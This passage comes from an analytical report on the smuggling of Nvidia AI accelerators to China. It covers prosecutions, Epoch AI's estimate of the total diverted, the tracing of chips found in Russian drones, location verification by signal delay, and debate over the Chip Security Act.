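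In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. It was working with customs officials to find out whether the companies had re-exported any chips they imported, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry is in effect applying the Kazakhstan method to two companies instead of a country. But if someone re-exported the chips under a false description, customs will find no matching record, and officials will still have to count the machines.

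Malaysia's home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said police had already been investigating alleged diversion since April 2025, but he would not say whether they had found evidence (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026). The government has since announced a wider review of AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

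Singapore has brought more criminal cases. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. Epoch AI's list of cases includes about 5,600 H100s linked to one of the men, Li Ming, and about 10,000 linked to the company Aperia, worth $390 million in all. In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight accelerators, the total would be more than 7,300.

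Like Hong Kong, Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such. It has instead used its ordinary fraud law, under which lying to a supplier can be a crime whatever the goods are. This also makes cases easier to prosecute, because prosecutors have to prove the false statement but not that a particular server reached China. However, fraud law cannot be used against a buyer who resells chips without having lied to anyone.

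The investigations have already affected companies that nobody accuses of smuggling. Bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had been halted, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). When Indian banks came under American pressure in 2024, a suspicious trade in electronics collapsed within weeks. In Malaysia, however, banks seem to be holding back from a whole industry, most of which may be legitimate, because they cannot tell which borrowers will keep their chips. Regular counts by an independent inspector would let honest operators show banks that they have kept theirs.

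## Small brokers, the grey market in China and the estimated total

The servers in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases were allegedly shipped in very large orders. Other sellers move a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, much as the Hong Kong traders do with microcontrollers. Their sales are harder to find, so any estimate of how many accelerators have reached China illegally depends on guesses about undetected smuggling.

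### Three American resellers

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that never dealt in property, as a front for buying Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged four people, including Janford's two owners and a man whose electronics company in Alabama allegedly supplied some of the chips. They allege that the group sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025 and received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

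Hao Global, a Houston company, operated on a larger scale. It and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in about eight months, using false shipping papers and more than $50 million from China. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for an invented brand. The authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

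Individual shipments could be small. Commerce Department agents stopped one in Atlanta that contained 32 chips, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $960,000.

In the newest and largest of the three cases, the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles on October 1, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official alleging that Lui sold the export-controlled technology to the Chinese government. Earthmade seems to have been a small business. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, described phoning it and reaching a recording that asked callers to leave a message for "Greg".

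MyNewsLA's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports further allegations from the indictment. Earthmade allegedly bought servers in 2023 and 2024, told the manufacturers they were for permitted customers, and sent them to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian companies allegedly paid it more than $176 million in ten months. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If all the servers cost that much and held eight accelerators each, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 accelerators.

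Prosecutors say that in March 2024 a co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. Lui was arrested more than two and a half years later, so the admission did not quickly expose the trade.

All three companies were in the United States, where prosecutors can seize goods and arrest people. A trader who buys servers in Taiwan and sells them through Malaysia may never be within their reach. Front companies can also be in unlikely industries. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia in six months.

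### An open market in China

Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts, so dealers can advertise them. According to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 active distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips, and spoke to 11. Many sellers had only dozens of chips, but one told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

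Grunewald and Fist looked for themselves on three Chinese websites: the marketplaces JD.com and Taobao, and the forum Baidu Tieba. They found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

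Their figure of around 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024 comes from these listings, which are weak evidence of quantity. Some were probably fake or for counterfeit goods, and several brokers may have advertised the same servers, each hoping to find a buyer first. But the largest deals probably never appear on a public website. Grunewald and Fist treated the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

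Not all the buyers are AI companies. One, an electrical-appliance maker, ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The order was large enough for Nvidia to require an inspection, so the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks before going to China.

### What the brokers charge

Reporters have described two other deals in enough detail to estimate the mark-up. In one, a broker handled 4,800 chips that cost about $180 million and sold for $230 million. In the other, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million sold for $103 million.

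First deal: 230 ÷ 180 − 1 = 28%

Second deal: 103 ÷ 50 − 1 = 106%

One broker seems to have charged almost four times the mark-up of the other, but their customers paid similar prices. The first deal worked out at about $48,000 per chip, including a share of the server, and the second at $51,500. The appliance maker paid $50,000. Brokers in a competitive market should charge similar prices, so the mark-ups probably differ because the brokers paid different amounts for the chips.

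The second cost, $25,000 per chip, looks too low, because Earthmade's 27 servers cost about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight chips. At Earthmade's price, the 2,000 chips would have cost $70 million, and the mark-up would fall to about 46%. A typical mark-up may therefore have been between 30% and 50%, near the 40% that Russian websites added to Texas Instruments' prices. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 50% to 100% over the manufacturer's price.

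Grunewald and Fist, however, concluded from press reports they collected that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States. Legal buyers may also have been paying well over the list price during a shortage. Delivery took weeks, not months, so in 2024 the controls had not made the chips very hard to get for a customer with enough money.

A similar percentage mark-up produces very different profits in the two trades. A 40% mark-up on an average order of Texas Instruments chips is worth about $430. Each of these two accelerator deals probably earned the sellers tens of millions of dollars, before they paid for freight, front companies and other middlemen.

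### Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the total in April 2026. It covers chips that had physically gone to China by the end of 2025 and leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Epoch AI started with a list of allegations from indictments and press investigations and converted the chips involved into H100-equivalents, counting an A100 as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half.

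| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's Company-1 | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia, Singapore | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Three brokers described in the press | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Li Ming, Singapore | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 |
| Two very small sellers | 66 | 21 |
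| **Epoch AI's total** | **157,000** | **282,000** |

The rows do not add up exactly because Epoch AI rounded some of them. Company-1 and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of the total, and the other cases together come to about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed. For Hao Global, it counted only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $53 million, a third of the $160 million in the government's announcement. The same rule would also exclude an October 2023 order in which, the US Department of Justice alleges, a buyer posing as a Thai company's representative asked for 750 servers for about $170 million. That purchase seems to have failed by February 2024, and The Daily Signal reported that Nvidia and Supermicro had alerted the authorities.

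### From the list to a total

Two corrections turn the list into an estimate. The first lowers the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumed that Company-1 passed on between half and all of its servers, and that Megaspeed passed on between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips. It then counted about 80% of what remained as true, to allow for inaccurate reporting in general.

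The second correction raises the estimate, because investigators miss most smuggling. If they detect a quarter of it, the true total is four times what they have found. Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25%, influenced by studies that estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

Dividing the list by that rate gives a much higher number than Epoch AI published:

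282,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,128,000

Epoch AI's median from this method was only about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from the first correction, which the simple division ignores. Taking the middle of each range gives:

Company-1: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.50 ≈ 55,000

All other cases: 30,000

Total after the general discount: 191,000 × 0.80 ≈ 153,000

Total after allowing for undetected cases: 153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

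The remaining gap of about 80,000 depends on how the estimate spreads probability within each range. Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation rather than just multiplying the middle values. In such a simulation, a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the total. If it picks low values for Megaspeed more often than high ones, for example, the median is lower.

The detection rate matters far more than anything else in the calculation:

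| Share of diversion detected | Total from the uncorrected list | Total after the first correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

Epoch AI gives two different upper bounds for this rate. Its main text has a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while an endnote has 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The endnote's figures fit together better. Epoch AI used a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, for some other inputs. The median of such a distribution is the square root of its two bounds multiplied together:

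√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245

√(0.10 × 0.80) = 0.283

The simulation therefore probably used a detection rate of 60%. Using 60% rather than 80% hardly affects the middle of the estimate, but it raises the low end. The corrected list implies at least 255,000 H100-equivalents at 60%, compared with 191,000 at 80%.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, and it could be higher or lower than the rate for tax evasion. Tax offices routinely examine returns, whereas most of the chip cases began with a tip or a reporter, so smuggling may be detected less often. But one very large smuggler is easier to notice than thousands of small tax cheats. If investigators tend to catch the biggest operations, they may have found well over a quarter of the chips even if they have found far fewer than a quarter of the smugglers.

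More cases have surfaced since April. Evertiq's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwan's charges in August concerned servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip than the B200. Earthmade's roughly 8,500 accelerators belong to the period that Epoch AI covered, so adding them to the list and multiplying by four again would count them twice. A 25% detection rate already implies three undiscovered chips for each one on the list, and new cases from those years are therefore expected under Epoch AI's model.

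### A second estimate, from the sellers

Every smuggled chip also has to reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the same total from that end. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, following a method that Grunewald and Fist had used. For 2024 the range was 38 to 150 sellers, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The middle of each range, again taking the square root of the bounds multiplied together, gives about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each:

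75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some companies arrange their own smuggling without going through the market. Epoch AI assumed that dealers handle about 82% of the chips, which raises the figure:

117,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

This is a simplified version, and in the full simulation a few very large sellers raise the average. Epoch AI raised the upper limit on a seller's volume for the months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales, because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold about $400 million of servers in that time. The newspaper estimated the whole trade in those months at more than $1 billion.

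The range is wide because the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold are both uncertain. In 2024, 38 sellers with 204 chips each would have sold fewer than 8,000 chips, while 150 sellers with 12,000 each would have sold 1.8 million. Over the whole period, this method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the estimate with less weight because both distributions have a long upper tail. If each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1,100,000, the median of each would be 500,000. The median of their average would be 650,000, because a high result and a low result average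 to more than 500,000.

Averaging also narrows the range, but the errors in the two methods may not partly cancel out, because the methods share some evidence. For example, the three brokers in the diversion table also appear on the resale side. It would be more cautious to combine the estimates by picking a result from one method or the other at random, which would keep the median between 530,000 and 700,000 and leave a wider range around it.

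### Why the three published estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers sent a median of about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their figure to 2025. Epoch AI compared both with its own results:

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
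| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range, both years | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in computing capacity but only about 23% higher in number of chips, so much of the disagreement is about which chip models the smugglers sold. Epoch AI assumed that they sold more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s in 2024, and that about half the chips in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

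The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 number of sellers and sales per seller from the same paper. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged average sales per seller, all three totals are wrong in the same direction.

They were unsure of their estimates. In October 2023 they gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and their later median estimate was 11 times that number. The 2025 paper modelled two routes, one through many small sellers and one through cloud companies that keep some of their chips and divert the rest. They gave only about a 20% chance that the second route was operating on a large scale alongside the first in 2024. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, it closely fits the second route, although much of its hardware may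 have arrived in 2025.

The cost of the chips is another rough check on the estimate. At $50,000 each, Epoch AI's median of about 450,000 chips for the two years would have cost Chinese buyers more than $22 billion. China had legally bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. The illegal trade could have been larger than the legal one, since the smuggled chips are much more powerful, but it would have required many payments that investigators have not yet found.

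### What would narrow the range

Settling the largest cases would improve the diversion estimate fastest. Using the middle values above, it would be about 430,000 H100-equivalents if Megaspeed sent nothing to China and about 790,000 if it sent all the missing chips. A reliable count at Megaspeed's data centres could therefore move the estimate by more than 350,000. Evidence from Liaw's trial could also change the estimate if it shows how many of the servers Company-1 bought went on to China.

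Investigators could not work out the detection rate from either result, but they could estimate it from serial numbers. If they recorded the numbers on 100 servers for sale in China and traced 25 to cases they already knew about, they would have evidence that they had detected about a quarter of the trade. The sample would have to include servers from more than the small dealers who advertise online, and collecting it would be difficult. Grunewald and Fist noted that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Ukraine has an easier task with microcontrollers, because its soldiers can collect them from Russian weapons.

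Grunewald and Fist proposed that BIS require owners to report when they move or sell more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months, giving the serial numbers and the new owner's name. They also recommended rewards for whistleblowers and location verification for the chips. A smuggler could file a false report, but BIS would then know who was supposed to have each chip and could ask to see it.

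With such a register, BIS could also check servers at random, as tax authorities audit random taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they miss. If it chose 400 exported servers and could not find 40, the missing share would be 10%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Some of the missing servers might be outside China, but the top of that range would be less than twice the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's range.

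## Tracing a chip after it has been sold

On August 12, 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a new jet-powered Russian attack drone, over Kyiv region. Yurchenko (2026) reported in *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* that Ukrainian military intelligence had found nearly 100 foreign parts in the wreckage. They included timing chips, which produce the regular pulse that synchronizes the rest of a circuit, with markings like those of CTS Corporation, an American company. The newest of these chips dated from March 2026, at most five and a half months before the drone was shot down.

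To stop the next delivery, investigators need to know who bought the chips. They try to trace a microcontroller from the wreckage of a weapon back towards the factory, but they rarely get far. AI accelerators are much better documented, and the seller may be able to check remotely whether one is still in the right country.

### What a date code shows

Most chipmakers print a date code on each chip, often four digits for the year and week of manufacture. A microcontroller in the Geran-4, apparently from STMicroelectronics, had the code 2606, meaning the sixth week of 2026, in early February. Its other markings showed that the company had assembled and tested it in Malaysia. A diode from the American company Vishay was made a week later.

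Of the 12 parts with readable dates, the oldest two were from 2024, so none of the 12 came from pre-war stocks. With these dates, STMicroelectronics would need to check only its shipments between February and August 2026. Parts this new have probably not spent years in a broker's surplus stock.

A date code can be false, because dishonest dealers sometimes reprint the markings on old or inferior chips to sell them as new. But the 2026 parts that Yurchenko described came from three manufacturers and all had date codes from January to March, which looks more like an ordinary purchase of new stock than relabeled chips.

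The main weakness is that thousands of chips share the same code. Suppose a manufacturer makes a batch of 30,000 microcontrollers, winds them onto ten reels and sells the reels to two distributors. The distributors cut up the reels and sell the chips to 60 customers. The manufacturer can use the code to find the two distributors, and they can name the 60 customers if they recorded which batch each one received. Otherwise, they can only list everyone who has bought that type of chip since February. Any of these customers may also have resold its chips.

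Investigators could get much further by combining several traces. Suppose the distributors have 10,000 customers altogether, and each trace narrows the search to 100 of them, or 1%. If honest customers buy different parts independently, the number of them who would appear on every list by chance is:

One part: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Two parts: 10,000 × 0.01² = 1

Three parts: 10,000 × 0.01³ = 0.01

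A large electronics factory buys so many parts that it might appear on every list, but investigators could quickly rule it out. A small trading company that appeared on all three would be an obvious suspect. The method fails if Russia bought each part through a different trader, and it works only if several manufacturers answer.

### How the manufacturers have answered

A trace request is a request for a manufacturer to say when and to whom it sold a particular chip. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that AMD took three to four months to answer such requests and that Intel took one to 14 months. By July 2024, Texas Instruments had received more than 100 and answered none.

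Fourteen months is long enough for two consignments, one after the other, to make the whole journey that the Geran-4 chips made. A late answer may still usefully reveal an owner or an address that turns up again, but it is unlikely to stop the company that sold the chips.

Texas Instruments' silence matters more than most companies' because Russia uses so many of its parts. InternetUA's *Американський слід у російських реактивних дронах* (2026) summarised an examination of the flight computer from another Geran-4 by the Ukrainian military news outlet Militarnyi. Of the 105 components its specialists identified, 61 came from Texas Instruments or National Semiconductor, which Texas Instruments bought in 2011.

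Manufacturers' replies to reporters in November 2026 were not much more informative. Yurchenko and her partners sent three companies photographs of the parts. STMicroelectronics described its compliance programme but did not discuss the microcontroller. Vishay said it had blocked shipments to Russia in February 2022 but did not explain the diode, and CTS did not reply. A company may tell the authorities more than it tells a newspaper, so these responses don't prove that nobody traced the parts.

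Ukraine has meanwhile collected far more evidence. According to YAC News, its Prosecutor General's Office has catalogued more than 16,000 foreign components and sent 28 requests for legal assistance to foreign governments. A government that accepts such a request can usually compel a company to hand over records, which an investigator cannot do by letter. Ukraine also records the serial numbers of the components it recovers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026), but most small chips have only a batch code.

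Russia has begun to remove the markings, which suggests that its drone factories think tracing is of some use. ForUA's *Росія не може виробляти сучасні дрони без іноземних технологій* (2026) cited Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russia uses lasers to erase the markings from Western parts, and Militarnyi found that someone had tried to scrape them off many of the processors. An expert can often still identify the manufacturer and model by opening the package, but not the production week or batch.

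### Why an accelerator is easier to trace

If an investigator finds an H200 server for sale in Shenzhen, the server and its accelerators have individual serial numbers. Nvidia can look up which server maker bought the chips, and the server maker can look up which customer bought the machine. These records identify one company instead of 60. That company may have resold the server, but since it paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for it, it ought to have an invoice naming the next buyer.

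Unlike a drone factory, the accelerator's owner also needs spare parts for broken servers and updates for their software. If someone in China asks for a repair and gives the serial number of a server sold in Thailand, Nvidia has a lead. A careful smuggler will not ask, and can repair one broken server with parts from another. The owner also needs a building with a large power supply, where an inspector can count the servers.

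American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to go to China, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which quoted Reuters. A tracker makes sense when one crate contains $300,000 of equipment, but in a box of microcontrollers it would work only until the first broker divided the contents among 20 customers.

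*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that in May 2025, long before he admitted that smuggling was happening, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one Nvidia system weighed nearly two tonnes. The weight makes a server easier to find but not much harder to move, because smugglers can hire lorries and aircraft.

Ukraine can collect chips from wrecked Russian drones, but American inspectors can rarely examine a smuggled accelerator inside China. It is therefore more practical to check which of the accelerators that are supposed to be in Malaysia or Thailand are missing.

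### Measuring distance by signal delay

Serial-number stickers are not enough to trace a chip, because people can move them to dummy servers, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Recent accelerators also have an electronic identity. Each one holds a secret key and can use it to sign messages that others can verify but not forge, a process called attestation.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explained how a government could combine attestation with a measurement of distance. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the accelerator, which signs a reply and sends it back. The server times the exchange. Because no signal can travel faster than light, that time sets a maximum distance between the server and the accelerator.

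Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space, but only about 200 in optical fibre. The signal has to go both ways, so half the time counts:

Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

For one millisecond in fibre: 1 ÷ 2 × 200 = 100 kilometres

Suppose an accelerator is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. If the landmark gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 400 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. This would hold even if the signal went by radio at nearly the speed of light, since the limit would then be 600 kilometres.

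A slow reply is much harder to interpret. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the accelerator could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, and a circle of that radius around Singapore includes all of Malaysia and part of southern China. An honest owner's machine could easily be this slow, because cables seldom run straight and busy network equipment delays signals. The landmark can send many messages and keep the fastest time. If the fastest time is still at least 25 milliseconds, while other machines at the declared site reply in two milliseconds, someone should visit the site.

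All these delays can only make an accelerator look further away than it is. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the check is hard to fool without stealing the key or tampering with the chip. A satellite-navigation receiver is more precise, but it can be given a false signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, preferred signal delay for this reason and estimated that it would cost less than $1 million to set up.

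The landmarks must be fairly close to the accelerators. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so for an accelerator on the Taiwanese side, a one-millisecond reply over fibre would rule out mainland China, but a two-millisecond reply would not. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research finding that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Since the chips already have the hardware to communicate, Nvidia would only have to update their firmware, the basic software that runs inside them.

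Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Alphabet uses something similar to locate its own AI chips, according to two people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This shows that a company can locate many chips this way, but Alphabet owns both the chips and the data centres. Nobody has yet tested the method on owners determined to defeat it.

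The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared signal delay with the alternatives. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise. His team considered on-site inspections, inspections by post and by video, inventory software, and several ways to locate a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspections and signal delay met all four criteria.

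They then simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions about costs and smuggling. On-site inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. This is a strong result, though a simulation includes only the conditions its designers thought of. Signal delay would be cheaper because a landmark can check every chip in a building daily without an inspector traveling there. Feldgoise still wanted inspectors to follow up suspicious results. He expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to end it.

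### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already sells accelerators that can work with its location software, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Customers would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia said it would also keep inspecting customers' sites. It has made joining its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

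Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported and a very small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement or said what will happen to a company that refuses. It also said that attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin models. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, but the H100 and H200 are older, so the software could not confirm the identity of many of the servers in the Supermicro case.

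It is not entirely clear how Fleet Intelligence finds a chip. Voltgrid News described signed reports from the chips, while EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that it also uses signal delay. Signal delay matters because a signed report proves which chip sent it but not where the chip was. Without a landmark to time the reply, BIS would have to trust the location reported by the customer's equipment.

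Even so, the requirement could have helped with Megaspeed. If all of its accelerators had reported regularly and 50,000 had then stopped, Nvidia would have known their serial numbers and the date. Investigators would still have had to find the machines, but they could have started looking at once.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make such checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Supporters now want to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee,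 Tim Scott, backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, about 280,000 more chips could reach China in that year. The mechanism would not have to use signal delay. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the definition also includes "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or come with very little warning, since otherwise an owner can hide problems before the inspector arrives. The Commerce Department could require surprise visits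 when it writes the rules, because "periodic" does not rule them out.

Supporters disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argued that companies would decide, and that the department could demand a second mechanism if necessary. Rehman read the March text as leaving the choice to the department. If companies could choose, some might prefer the cheapest method. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, listed companies' own statements among the permitted methods. Such statements may be unreliable, as Company-1 allegedly gave Supermicro many false ones.

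The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about his account. But the company has acknowledged that it could build a system to send limited location information, and it now plans to require some customers to use one. The basic check therefore appears feasible, though no one has tested a version that a rich and determined smuggler could not defeat.

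Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also support the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They know the business, but they might gain customers from the law.

### Objections to location checks

Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring any of these. It also argued that the location check needs only software and locates a chip to within about 50 miles. This answers the privacy concern well, because BIS would learn which country a machine was in but not what work it was doing. A monitoring program that also sent temperatures and workloads to Nvidia would reveal much more, so a law could limit the check to an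 identity and a time.

The security risk is harder to dismiss. Any program that answers messages from outside can have flaws, and an attacker who found one might reach thousands of data centres. The program can be small and open to public inspection, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Data centres already accept a similar risk whenever they install new firmware.

Foreign buyers may also worry that later American laws will be stricter. Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, and the licence would be checked before the chip could connect. A cloud company in Malaysia could reasonably fear that an American government would withdraw its licence in a trade dispute. The Chip Security Act would not allow this, but a buyer who expects to use a machine for five years has to consider later laws. Some buyers may choose Chinese accelerators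 for that reason. Others might welcome the checks, which could reassure their banks as an inspector's count would.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location does not show who uses or controls it. An accelerator in Singapore might be serving an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China might control it. This is true, and location checks also do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, which is a matter for the remote-access rules. But nearly all the prosecutions in 2025 and 2026 concerned machines that physically went to China, and a location check could have exposed those.

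Tracing software could do little about accelerators already smuggled into China. Nvidia can offer a firmware update for accelerators it has sold, but nobody running smuggled ones has a reason to install it. If honest owners outside China installed it, investigators would have fewer machines to ask about. New sales are easier to cover because the seller can require the software before shipping.

Some honest owners keep their machines offline, often to protect military or medical data. The CAIS Action Fund pointed out that the bill would let inspectors visit such data centres instead. Chips in storage can't respond to location checks either, so a missing response alone should not count as proof of smuggling. Another design needs no outside connection. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an industry source described systems that regularly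 check whether the machines normally near them are still there, so that a thief would have to move them all together. This would catch someone who removed a few servers, but it might not catch Company-1, which allegedly sent whole orders to China.

The checks will probably catch careless smugglers first. A well-funded group might manage to make a chip in China appear to be elsewhere, but it would need technical skill and would have to repeat the work for thousands of chips. Smugglers now need mainly a front company and false papers.

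### Could a microcontroller do the same?

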